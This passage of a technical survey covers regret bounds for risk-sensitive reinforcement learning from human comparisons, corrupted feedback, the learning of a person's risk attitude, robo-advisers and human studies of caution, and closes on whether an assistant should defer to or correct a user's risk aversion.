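Zhao, Aguilar Escamill and colleagues (2024), in *RA-PbRL*, object to the fixed reference. In their version, the machine chooses two plans in every episode, the human compares the results, and regret counts both plans. A fixed reference then makes regret grow linearly, because the reference never improves. A reference worth 0.3 less than the best plan adds 3,000 to the regret over 10,000 comparisons.

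This objection is stronger when the human has to experience the reference again for every comparison. A passenger can compare today's ride with one she remembers, so a bad reference ride affects her only once. Someone who compares two answers from a language model may have to read the bad one every time. A poor reference can also stop being informative. Once the machine's rides are much better than the reference, the passenger prefers them almost every time, and her answers fall on the flat part of the link function.

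The RA-PbRL algorithm keeps every plan that could still be the best given the data, then runs the two whose values might differ most. It also allows rewards that can't be divided into a separate reward for each step, as when a passenger wants one scenic stretch but gains nothing from a second.

Zhao, Aguilar Escamill and colleagues argue that the risk measure should depend only on total rewards, because comparisons reveal only totals. They criticise the earlier method for dividing the total among the steps, which can be done in many ways. One of their own lemmas weakens this criticism. When a reward can be split into steps, iterated CVaR has the same value whether the planner adds rewards along the way or only at the end, because an amount already earned shifts the CVaR by that same amount. A plan therefore gets the same score under all divisions with the same totals.

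For static CVaR, with S states, A actions and D numbers describing each trajectory, their upper bound is of order

(1/α) · (S² · A · H^(3/2) + D) · √T,

leaving out logarithms. Their lower bound also grows like √T but does not contain α, and its proof follows an earlier one for risk-neutral learners. At α = 0.05, the upper bound thus includes a factor of 20 that the lower bound does not show to be necessary.

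For iterated CVaR, their bounds depend on how rare the important states are. Let w be the smallest nonzero probability with which any plan reaches any state. The upper bound contains 1/√w, which is 100 when w is 1 in 10,000, and a similar term for rare features of a trajectory. They give hard cases in which these factors are unavoidable. If reaching a state requires a bad outcome of probability α at every transition, w is α^(H−1) and 1/√w is α^(−(H−1)/2), the same power of α as in the lower bound of Chen, Du and colleagues.

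The experiments used a simulated problem with four states, three actions and six steps, at values of α from 0.05 to 0.4. The algorithm's regret grew linearly at first and then more slowly, and was lower when α was higher. In bad scenarios, it had much less regret than a risk-neutral method and the fixed-reference method. However, the regret measure counted both plans in each pair, which by itself puts the fixed-reference method at a disadvantage.

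### Why honest answers cost only the square root

Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, return to static CVaR and a fixed reference, but they let an adversary tamper with the answers. The adversary sees each answer and can flip up to C of them in total. The reward is a weighted sum of d known features, such as minutes, tolls and traffic lights, and the machine has to learn the weights. If it already knows the transition probabilities, its regret is at most about

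(d/κ) · √(T/α) + d · C/(κ · α),

leaving out logarithms and smaller terms.

Both powers of α come from writing CVaR as a weighted average of outcomes. The weights average 1, and none can exceed 1/α. The worst outcomes get the maximum weight and the rest get zero. For example, on the uncertain road to the airport at α = 0.2, the worst fifth of trips gets a weight of 5, so the score is 5 × (0.1 × 60 + 0.1 × 20) = 40 minutes, as before.

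In episode t, let q_t be the weight of the trajectory that occurred and W_t the machine's uncertainty about that trajectory's reward. An optimistic machine chooses a bad plan only when it overestimates the plan's reward, and these overestimates matter in proportion to the weights. The expected regret of the episode is therefore at most the average of q_t · W_t. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of these products over all episodes is at most

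√(Σ q_t²) · √(Σ W_t²).

The second factor is about d/κ and grows only logarithmically with T, because each comparison reduces the uncertainty about similar trajectories. The first factor depends on the average squared weight. At α = 0.05, the weight is 20 in one episode out of 20 and zero in the others. The weight averages 1, but its square averages 400/20 = 20, which is 1/α. The first factor is therefore about √(T/α), or 4.5 times as large as for a risk-neutral human. A proof that used only the maximum weight of 20 would give a first factor of (√T)/α.

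This penalty is much smaller than the one for iterated CVaR. With three features, α = 0.05 and total rewards within 1 of the reference, the honest-answer term falls below the largest possible regret after about 1,200 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The number of steps does not appear in this term.

### What a flipped answer can do

An adversary can avoid the averaging that limits this added regret. It can flip answers to mislead the machine about the worst 5% of trajectories, where each error counts 20 times as much.

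To limit the damage from flipped answers, Ni and Lai give less weight to comparisons that involve features the machine still has little data on. The machine sets this weight before it receives the answer, which limits how far one flip can move its estimate. But this also slows learning from honest answers, and the slowdown grows with the number of flips the machine has to guard against. If it affects learning about trajectories in the worst tail, the resulting loss is again multiplied by up to 1/α.

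At α = 0.05 and T = 10,000, √(T/α) is 447 and each flipped answer adds 20 to the bound. About 22 flips, or 0.2% of the answers, therefore add as much to the bound as learning from all the honest answers. For a risk-neutral human, it would take 100 flips.

These are upper bounds, so they do not show that every method must lose 1/α per flip. The machine also needs, in advance, a limit on the number of flips. The guarantee fails if that limit is too low, and a limit that is too high makes the bound larger than necessary, even when no flips occur.

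### When the machine also has to learn how the world works

If the machine does not know the transition probabilities, Ni and Lai add a term of order

(H/α) · (S · A + S · √(A · T)).

They illustrate the factor of 1/α with a single step that pays 0 with probability p, where p is at most α, and otherwise pays 1. Its CVaR is 1 − p/α, so a change of ε in p changes the CVaR by ε/α. At α = 0.05, reducing p from 3% to 2% raises the CVaR from 0.4 to 0.6, but raises the average only from 0.97 to 0.98.

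The machine can estimate the probability of a rare event with a smaller absolute error, so this sensitivity does not by itself make regret grow like 1/α. After n trials, its estimate of p is off by about √(p/n), which is at most √(α/n). Dividing by α gives an error in the CVaR of about 1/√(α · n). The regret is then about √(T/α), the same rate as for learning from honest answers.

Work on static CVaR with known rewards supports this calculation. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (Wang, Kallus and Sun, 2023) proves a lower bound of order √(S · A · T/α) for total rewards between 0 and 1. It also gives an algorithm that matches this bound, up to logarithms, under a continuity assumption about the distribution of total reward. Without that assumption, its upper bound is √(S · A · T)/α. *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI* (Chen,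 2026) shows that the same algorithm achieves the better rate without the assumption.

The new proof uses another formula for CVaR. For any threshold b between 0 and 1, take b minus 1/α times the average shortfall below b. CVaR is the largest value this gives over all thresholds. A threshold of 0 gives 0, so the best threshold gives at least 0, and its average shortfall is at most αb, which is at most α. The shortfall lies between 0 and 1, so its variance is no larger than its average. The variance is therefore at most α, apart from estimation error, and the machine can estimate the average shortfall to within about √(α/n), as in the calculation above.

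Smaller terms in this bound still contain 1/α. With ten states, three actions, five steps and α = 0.05, they dominate the bound for about the first 225 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The practical version of the algorithm also rounds rewards to a grid, and a grid spacing of η can add as much as H · η/α to the regret of each episode. With five steps and α = 0.05, a spacing of 0.01 can add as much as 1, which is the largest possible regret for an episode.

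The proof also assumes that the machine knows the reward function. It suggests that the 1/α in Ni and Lai's transition term may come from their method rather than from the problem, but it does not show whether this holds when the machine also learns rewards from comparisons.

### A test with flipped answers

Ni and Lai tested their method on a simulated two-step problem. The machine chose one of nine controllers, each of which led to one of four outcomes with different probabilities. They used 6,000 episodes, α = 0.2 and 20 flipped answers. They ran ten trials of each of four kinds of attack and compared the method with one that also allowed for flips but weighted every comparison equally. The table shows the range of average final regret across the four attacks.

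| Method | Transitions known | Transitions unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Less weight on uncertain comparisons | 2,603–2,700 | 3,559–3,630 |
| Equal weights | 5,367–5,505 | 5,943–6,026 |

When the transitions were known, the weighted method had lower regret in all ten trials under every attack. Having to learn the transitions added between 890 and 977 to its average regret.

A third method ignored flips and could still have lower regret than the methods that guarded against them. But its confidence sets, which are supposed to contain the true reward, failed more often as the number of flips rose. With known transitions, they contained the true reward throughout in eight of ten trials at 60 flips and in none at 80. With unknown transitions, the sets for rewards and transitions both held in eight trials at 40 flips and in none at 60 or more.

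This is possible because many reward functions share the same best plan, so a confidence set can exclude the true reward and still lead to a good plan. Wider sets also make an optimistic machine try more plans that turn out badly. In those cases, protection raised regret by more than the attacks did. A worse attack could reverse the result, and the careless method has no guarantee against one. But the test gives no reason to expect guarding against flips to lower regret in practice.

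The problem was also small enough that the machine could find the most optimistic plan by checking every policy. The theorems assume that the machine can always find this plan exactly, which may be much harder in a larger problem.

### The comparison with exponential utility

For a total reward R instead of a cost, exponential utility with risk aversion k is

−(1/k) · log E[exp(−kR)].

Suppose an episode has ten steps, each worth at most 1. Someone with k = 0.1 values a fair coin toss between 0 and 10 at about 3.8, and someone with k = 0.5 values it at about 1.4. The bounds below apply when the machine knows k and sees the rewards directly, so they show the effect of risk aversion without the difficulty of learning from comparisons.

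Fei, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, proved the first regret bounds for this objective. Their upper bounds grow like √T but contain the factor (e^(3kH²) − 1)/(kH²), which is about 10^12 for k = 0.1 and ten steps. Fei, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Exponential Bellman Equation and Improved Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, reduced this factor to (e^(kH) − 1)/(kH), which is about 1.7 in the same example and about 29 with k = 0.5.

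The old analysis allowed an error to grow by a factor of e^(kH) at each of the H steps. The new one tracks errors in the exponential of the value. Each step's reward is at most 1, so each step multiplies an error by at most e^k, and the whole episode multiplies it by at most e^(kH). The algorithm also explores less towards the end of an episode, when less reward remains to be earned.

The 2020 paper also gives a lower bound that contains e^(kH/2), and concludes that an exponential factor is unavoidable. In *Bridging Distributional and Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Provable Regret Bounds*, Liang and Luo (2022) say that the proof contains errors. They instead prove a lower bound that contains e^(kH/6), but only for people who seek risk, so it does not cover the risk-averse people in this section.

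A rough calculation suggests that the regret is exponential for them too. Suppose a plan fails with probability e^(−kH), earning nothing if it fails and the full H otherwise. A small error ε in this probability changes the utility by about ε · e^(kH)/(2k). After T episodes, the machine's estimate of the probability is off by about √(e^(−kH)/T). Substituting this error for ε gives a loss per episode of about e^(kH/2)/(2k · √T), or about e^(kH/2) · √T/(2k) over all T episodes. This total has the same exponent as the 2020 bound, and the calculation applies once T is large enough for some failures to have occurred.

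An exponential factor in these bounds means that the machine may need exponentially many episodes before its average loss becomes small. The loss in each episode is not exponentially large, since regret can never exceed H per episode.

Episode length also affects regret differently here than under iterated CVaR. The exponent kH depends on the largest possible total reward in an episode, so it would not grow with longer episodes if the rewards per step shrank enough to keep that total the same. Under iterated CVaR, extra steps can raise regret even if the total reward always lies between 0 and 1, because each step can make the decisive states rarer.

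### Why the machine has to know α

Every method in this section takes α or k as an input. The machine cannot learn that input from the comparisons, because the human judges trajectories that have already happened. The probability of her answer is σ(r₁ − r₂), which depends on the rewards of those two trajectories but not on α. If the machine's prior treats α and the rewards as independent, her answers therefore do not change its belief about α under Bayes' rule.

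Two passengers are choosing between the steady and the uncertain road to the airport. Both prefer a 20-minute trip to a 60-minute one by the same amount. However, the passenger with α = 0.2 should take the steady road, which is 10 minutes better by her measure, while the passenger with α = 0.5 should take the uncertain road, which is 2 minutes better by hers. If the machine considers the two values of α equally likely, its best choice is the steady road, with an expected regret of 1 minute per trip. This expected regret stays the same after any number of comparisons, so the machine's total regret is linear in T.

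A wrong value of α causes the same problem. If the machine assumes 0.2 and the true value is 0.5, it loses 2 minutes on every trip. The theorems still hold, but they bound regret for a passenger with α = 0.2, not for the actual passenger.

Comparisons can reveal that a passenger minds the sixtieth minute of a trip more than the twentieth. These models include that preference in her reward function, and α applies in addition to it. The machine could also learn something about α indirectly if its prior linked the two, for instance because people who hate delays tend to be cautious, but it would then be relying on a pattern in the population. Her own answers would depend on α only if she compared the roads before knowing how long either trip would take.

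## Learning a risk attitude that is not known in advance

Neither comparisons of finished trips nor choices between certain outcomes reveal a passenger's risk attitude. When one road always takes 20 minutes and another always takes 30, cautious and easy-going passengers both take the faster one. Lazzati and Metelli (2024) prove a general version of this in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*. In their model, a person maximises the average of U(G), where G is her total reward over an episode and U is an increasing utility function that expresses her attitude to risk. If every action has a certain outcome, U doesn't affect her best plan, so a machine can't learn U by watching her.

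### Which choices reveal it

Even a choice between uncertain outcomes may reveal nothing about a person's risk attitude. If a trip can only be on time or late by a fixed amount, every passenger takes the road with the smaller chance of being late, however cautious she is. *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal, 2023) therefore requires at least three different outcomes.

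Suppose the coast road has a 50% chance of a 30-minute delay and the tunnel has a 20% chance of a 60-minute delay, with otherwise no delay on either route. For α between 0.2 and 0.5, the CVaR of the delay is 30 minutes on the coast road and 12/α minutes in the tunnel, so a passenger who minimizes CVaR takes the coast road if her α is below 0.4. But a passenger who judges by the average would also take the coast road if she minded a 60-minute delay three times as much as a 30-minute one.

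Cheng and colleagues prove that there is always another choice that would tell two such passengers apart. Their theorem covers any two different combinations of a cost function and a risk measure, provided each risk measure is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels. It also requires a limit on how much weight the measure can give to the worst outcomes, which rules out a passenger who considers only the worst case.

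Under plain CVaR, a machine can learn a passenger's preferences from choices between rare delays, but it needs choices involving frequent delays to learn α. Let the short delay be c times as bad as the long one. If the chance of delay on each road is below α, CVaR divides both averages by α, so α cancels and the choice depends on c but not on α. Suppose one passenger has c = 0.5 and α = 0.4, while another has c = 0.4 and judges by the average. Both are indifferent between the coast road and the tunnel. But if they must choose between a 10% chance of the short delay and a 4.5% chance of the long one, the first passenger risks the long delay and the second risks the short one.

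Cheng and colleagues use a finite list of candidate types and ask the person to choose in a series of situations. The more regret her choices would have if she were a given type, the more probability that type loses. They prove that random questions eventually concentrate all the probability on the true type. In simulations, questions designed to separate the leading candidates did this much faster. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and it assumes that she always chooses what is best for her.

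Even when the machine knows the rewards, watching someone in a single situation is rarely enough to learn her risk attitude. Suppose a person takes €10 instead of a coin toss for €0 or €20. If her utility function U has U(0) = 0 and U(20) = 20, her choice shows only that U(10) is at least 10. If U(10) is 11, she would give up the €10 for a 60% chance of €20, which has an expected utility of 12. If it is 19, she would refuse even a 90% chance. A machine that assumed 11 when the truth was 19 would take the 60% gamble for her and lose her 7 units of expected utility each time. Lazzati and Metelli prove that two utility functions can both fit everything a person does in one environment but share no best plan in another. Observing her best plans in every possible environment would identify U exactly.

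A person's choices can also depend on how much she has already won. Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 lab members what they would do at each point of a small game with money at stake. Ten of them gave different answers for the same situation depending on their winnings so far.

Mean-variance also leaves scale ambiguous. If a passenger values each minute at b, a trip with mean m and variance v scores bm + λb²v = b(m + λbv). Someone with b = 1 and λ = 0.05 therefore ranks all roads exactly as someone with b = 5 and λ = 0.01 does. The machine doesn't need to tell them apart until something other than time matters, such as a toll. Of the two airport roads, both passengers prefer the one that always takes 30 minutes, but the first would pay a toll of at most 1.2 for it and the second up to 6.

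### When caution looks like a mistake

A passenger may also take the steady road because she is wrong about the traffic. Someone who judges the uncertain airport road by CVaR with α = 1/3 gives its hour-long trips three times their actual weight and scores the road at 32 minutes. Someone who cares only about the average, but believes that 30% of trips are slow rather than the actual 10%, gives it the same score. Telling both passengers the true frequency distinguishes them, because only the second should then switch roads.

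Random error is easier to rule out. In the usual model of noisy choice, the option with the lower average reward has at most an even chance of being chosen. If a passenger takes the steady road on 16 of 20 independent trips, error alone would produce a count this high less than 1% of the time.

These tests work because they change what she knows or repeat the same choice. Observation without such tests can leave the question open. De Peuter and Kaski, in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that a machine cannot always identify both a person's rewards and her biases from her behaviour.

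A machine that ignores a person's risk aversion may still fit her choices by learning the wrong preferences. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, using a simulated robot moving among pedestrians. Artificial users compared actions that each had 50 possible outcomes. Some users judged each action by its average outcome, and others followed cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics in which people overweight rare events and mind losses more than they enjoy equal gains.

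For the prospect-theory users, regret fell steadily when the learner estimated reward weights and risk parameters together, but stayed higher when the learner assumed users judge by the average. For users who did judge by the average, the simpler learner had lower regret because it had fewer parameters to estimate. Tung and colleagues measured regret on new scenes but did not prove a bound, and their study included no real people.

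### What a wrong estimate loses

How much an error matters depends on the decision. As an illustration, suppose an investor puts a share w of her money into a risky fund with average excess return μ and variance σ². Her risk aversion is θ, and her utility is

wμ − (θ/2)w²σ².

The best share is μ/(θσ²), which gives a utility of μ²/(2θσ²). A machine that believes her risk aversion is θ′ invests μ/(θ′σ²) instead. Substituting this share into her utility gives a loss of

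μ²/(2θσ²) · (1 − θ/θ′)².

With an excess return of 6% a year, a standard deviation of 20% and θ = 3, the best share is one half, and the fund is worth 1.5% a year to her after allowing for risk. If the machine's estimate of θ is half the true value, it invests everything and she loses the entire 1.5%. If the estimate is twice the true value, she loses only 0.375%. If it is 10% too high, she loses about 0.012%.

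Small errors matter little because utility is flat near the best share. If the relative error after t rounds is about 1/√t, the machine loses about 1/t of the fund's value to her in that round. Regret therefore grows like log T, and over 1,000 rounds it totals roughly what ideal investing would have earned in seven rounds.

This calculation assumes that she provides new evidence in every round at no loss to herself. If each question instead lowers her utility by q, and the machine loses k/n per round after n answers, then asking n times and acting alone for T rounds loses about qn + kT/n. This total is smallest when n = √(kT/q), where it equals 2√(qkT), so regret grows like √T.

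A choice between two fixed options has no such flat region. On the airport roads, suppose the passenger's λ is 0.05 and the machine can choose only one road or the other. The machine loses nothing if its estimate is above a threshold of about 0.042, and loses 1.2 on every trip if its estimate is below. Regret stops growing once the estimate stays on the same side of the threshold as her λ. If her λ is Δ away from the threshold, the machine needs about 1/Δ² observations to find the correct side, and each wrong trip loses an amount proportional to Δ. Total regret is then about 1/Δ, which reaches √T in the hardest case, when Δ is near 1/√T.

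If every trip offers a different pair of roads, the thresholds vary. The chance that a threshold falls between the estimate and the true value is about 1/√t, and the loss when it does is also about 1/√t. The expected loss is therefore about 1/t, and regret grows like log T, as it does for the investor.

The two kinds of choice also differ in how much they reveal. An investor who picks her own share w without error reveals θ with one choice, because θ = μ/(wσ²). A passenger choosing between two roads reveals only whether her λ is above the threshold. Oki and Sakaue (2026) make the general point in *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* that one best choice from a curved set of options reveals the direction of a person's objective, while one from a set with corners leaves a range of possible directions.

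Misjudging risk aversion can also raise regret in control problems, where a machine steers a system over several steps. *Regret Bounds for Episodic Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2024) reports simulations in which an algorithm designed for a risk-neutral person had higher regret when it served a risk-averse one.

### A robo-adviser that asks and then acts alone

Alsabah and colleagues study an automated adviser that knows how the market behaves but not how risk-averse its client is. Each month the market is in one of several states, and her risk aversion can differ between them. The adviser follows a simple rule:

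1. If it has asked her fewer than C times in the current state, it asks her to choose a portfolio.
2. It works out which risk aversion would make that portfolio the best one, and averages this value with those from her earlier choices in the same state.
3. After C answers, it rounds the average to the nearest value on a list of possible risk aversions and invests without asking.

Each question takes up the investor's time, which counts as a loss κ, so the adviser has a reason to stop asking even though she sometimes makes mistakes in her answers. The model assumes that her mistakes vary from choice to choice but average out to her true risk aversion. Alsabah and colleagues say the analysis extends to investors who consistently over- or underestimate their risk aversion, but the adviser would presumably need to know how large that bias is.

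If an investor's mistakes have variance s² and neighbouring values on the list differ by ξ, then 1 + 4s²/(δξ²) answers are enough to find the right value with probability at least 1 − δ. An investor who never makes mistakes needs to answer only once in each market state. If her choices are spread evenly up to 3 either side of the true value and the list has steps of 0.1, the formula gives about 12,400 answers for 90% confidence, which would take more than a thousand years at one answer a month.

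In simulation, far fewer answers were enough. Alsabah and colleagues fitted the model to US business-cycle data and Vanguard's market forecasts, with three market states, possible risk aversions from 2.2 to 8.3 and mistakes of the size just described. They set κ at 0.08% of the investment, the value of an hour's work each month for someone with \$37,500 invested. Within two years, an adviser that asked only five questions per market state had a yearly performance close to that of one that knew the investor's risk aversion from the start. Asking more questions lowered the adviser's early rewards and raised its later ones.

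Finding the investor's exact risk aversion on the list takes 12,400 answers, but a good portfolio needs far less precision. Under the loss formula, for an investor with a risk aversion of 5 in the medium-volatility market, using the average of five answers typically leaves a loss of roughly 0.004% a month, about a twentieth of the price of one more question.

The adviser also did better than an investor who made her own decisions, even when deciding took her no time, because averaging removed some of her mistakes. When deciding did take time, the adviser outperformed an investor who made no mistakes, even if the adviser's own client made large ones.

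The main theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the adviser's expected reward over the next τ periods is within ε of the best possible, except in a limited number of periods. That number is of order

(τ² · r_max · ΣC(s)/ε) · log(1/δ),

where r_max is the largest reward in a period and ΣC(s) is the total number of questions over all market states. It is polynomial in the quantities that describe the problem.

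A guarantee of this kind limits the number of periods in which the adviser may do badly, whereas regret measures its total loss. The guarantee also allows a loss of up to ε over every τ periods indefinitely, which would make regret grow linearly. Alsabah and colleagues suggest measuring regret in future work, especially for people with short investment horizons.

Their argument nevertheless implies a regret bound. The adviser loses a limited amount on each question and nothing afterwards if it has found the right value of risk aversion. The chance of a wrong value falls exponentially with the number of answers, so about log T questions reduce it to 1/T, and expected regret grows like log T. The paper states a version of the exponential bound, but its formula omits a square that the proof requires. With the square restored, and using the figures above, the regret bound becomes informative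 only after about 310,000 months. If risk aversion could take any value instead of one from a list, the adviser would face the √T trade-off between asking and acting.

### Learning preferences and risk attitude together

The adviser knows everything about its client except her risk aversion. The closest regret bounds for a machine that must also learn her preferences come from online inverse linear optimisation. In each round, the machine recommends one of the available options and then sees which one she would choose. Her score for an option is a weighted sum of its features, with unknown weights. Regret is the score of her choice minus the score of the recommendation, summed over rounds.

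Mean-variance fits this form. A passenger might score a road by its average time, its toll and the variance of its time, each multiplied by a negative weight. The weights on time and toll express her preferences, and the weight on variance also reflects her attitude to risk. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2025) proves a regret bound of order n log T for n unknown weights. Applied to the passenger, the theorem would bound regret when both her preferences and her attitude to risk are unknown, although the paper does not discuss risk attitudes.

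Let c be her true weights, ĉ the machine's estimate, x her choice and x̂ the recommendation. Because x̂ is the best option under ĉ, the product ĉ · (x̂ − x) is never negative. Adding it to the round's regret gives

z = (ĉ − c) · (x̂ − x),

so the sum of these z's is at least as large as the regret. The learning algorithm guarantees that, for a suitable small number η, the sum of z is at most about (n log T)/η plus η times the sum of z². Since z lies between 0 and some limit B, z² is at most Bz. Choosing η as a small fraction of 1/B makes the last term a fraction of the sum itself, which leaves a bound of order B · n · log T.

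Other results remove the dependence on T. Oki and Sakaue cite a bound of order 1/Δ² when the true weights always stay at least Δ away from the point where her choice would change. *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (2026) proves, without assuming such a gap, that expected regret never exceeds 2²¹ · √d for d unknown weights. No algorithm can improve on the √d growth. But the constant is about two million, so with three weights the bound is uninformative for about the first 1.8 million rounds.

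If she makes mistakes that lose her a total of D, the bound of Sakaue and colleagues becomes n log T + √(D · n · log T). With n = 3 weights, T = 10,000 rounds and an average loss of 0.1 per round (D = 1,000), the bound is about 190, ignoring constants. But it compares the machine with her actual choices. Compared with her best choices, the machine could lose another 1,000, so it could repeat her mistakes and still satisfy the bound.

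The same approach works for someone who maximises expected utility over a fixed set of outcomes. If trips can take only 20, 30 or 60 minutes, the machine can learn how bad each duration is for her, with her risk attitude already included. It then doesn't need to separate her preferences from her risk attitude to achieve low regret. But the number of unknowns grows with the number of outcomes, and what the machine learns doesn't carry over to a 45-minute trip.

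CVaR is harder. If the machine knows the reward of each outcome, a score that averages CVaRs at several fixed levels with unknown weights is still linear in those weights. If the rewards are unknown too, changing them can change which outcomes count as the worst, and the score is no longer linear.

*Inverse Multiobjective Optimization Through Online Learning* (2020) allows noisy decisions and tests its method on portfolio choice, where the objectives are return and risk. It proves a regret bound of order √T, but the loss measures how well the model fits the person's decisions, so the bound doesn't directly limit what the person loses by following the machine.

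None of these papers proves a regret bound for an assistance game in which the machine learns both preferences and risk attitude from the human's actions. Cheng and colleagues identify both but give no rate, and Lazzati and Metelli leave the problem of learning both to future work. The linear bounds hold only if the human reveals her own choice after every recommendation, which removes much of the point of having an assistant. They also assume that her weights never change, whereas *Learning Risk Preferences from Investment Portfolios Using Inverse Optimization* (2020) treats risk preference as varying over time.

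### How people behave under risk

Kwon, Biyik and colleagues tested whether machines predict people better when they account for people's attitudes to risk. They compared the usual noisy-choice model with cumulative prospect theory in *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (2020) and a later workshop version.

In the driving study, participants imagined returning a rental car and approaching a yellow light. Running a red light meant a \$500 fine, and stopping meant a late fee. The light turned red either 95% or 5% of the time. Kwon and colleagues also varied whether participants had eight seconds or unlimited time, and whether they learned the probability directly, inferred it from other people's experiences or had to guess.

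Most participants stopped in every condition, even when the light rarely turned red and accelerating was better on average. Most of them also stopped when they knew the exact probability, so false beliefs about the light cannot fully explain their caution. When one option was much better than the other, participants chose it 93% of the time.

Prospect theory and the noisy-choice model predicted choices equally well when the light usually turned red, but prospect theory did better when the light rarely turned red. Overall, prospect theory's error was −5.7 and the noisy-choice model's was −3.3, measured as the logarithm of the gap between predicted and actual shares of choices, so lower is better. The significance tests appear to compare 30 fitted versions of each model per condition, so they don't measure how much the result would vary with different participants.

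The second task was to stack cups beside a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points and never fell, while an unstable one earned 105 points but collapsed 80% of the time, so it averaged 21 points. Most participants chose the stable tower (84% of those online and 75% of those in the lab). A robot using the noisy-choice model predicted that people would build the unstable tower, so it got in their way and had to replan. People finished more efficiently with a robot that used the risk-aware model, and they preferred working with it.

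In these studies, the researchers fitted the risk-aware model to data from groups of people. A machine that meets a new partner has to learn her attitude to risk while working with her. *Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind* (Smith and Zhang, ICML 2025) presents a method for this, in which the machine reasons about how sensitive to risk its partner is and adapts its plans. In simulations, it coordinated better than a machine that assumed its partner was rational, and it complied better with her risk preferences. Because the partners were also simulated, the study tests whether a machine can adapt to this model of behaviour but does not show how well the model fits real people.

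### Should the machine serve the attitude or correct it?

Kwon and colleagues call the stable tower a suboptimal choice because it earns one point less on average, a view that calls for ordinary regret. Capponi and colleagues would treat the caution behind that choice as part of what the person wants, which calls for risk-adjusted regret.

The losses from wrongly deferring to her caution and wrongly overruling it may be very unequal. Suppose the machine can build either tower for her. If her caution is a mistake and the machine goes along with it, she loses an average of one point. If she really does judge by CVaR at level 0.5, the unstable tower is worth nothing to her, and building it loses 20 points. The machine should then overrule her only if it is more than 95% sure that her caution is a mistake. If she built many towers and judged the total number of points by the same measure, she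 would need roughly 1,100 of them before the unstable design came out ahead.

Correction is easier to justify when a person's choices conflict with one another or rest on false information. The robo-adviser averages several of her choices to correct for random variation, which assumes that it should serve her typical attitude. A passenger who overestimates the chance of heavy traffic needs better information. If the machine treats her as risk-averse, it will be too cautious in other decisions where her beliefs are accurate.

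Prospect theory raises a harder problem, because a person's choice can depend on what she compares the outcomes with. Suppose one road always takes 30 minutes and another is equally likely to take 20 or 36. Tversky and Kahneman estimated that losses count about 2.25 times as much as gains. Ignoring the theory's other features, a passenger who expects a 30-minute trip values the uncertain road at 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 2.25 × 6 = −1.75 and the steady one at 0, so she takes the steady road. If she expects 36 minutes, the steady road is a gain of 6 and the uncertain road an average gain of 8, so she takes the uncertain one. The taxi could therefore change her apparent attitude to risk by quoting a different arrival time, and if it served whatever attitude she revealed, it would be serving one it had helped to create.

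De Peuter and Kaski avoid some of this difficulty by having the machine advise instead of act. Their assistant infers a person's rewards and biases together and suggests actions that she is free to reject. In simulations of planning a day trip and managing inventory, this earned more reward than learning her preferences and then acting for her. Letting the assistant act as well as advise earned more still, but weakened her control over the result. They also argue that a machine acting alone must be more cautious while it is unsure of her preferences, because she can't stop a bad decision.
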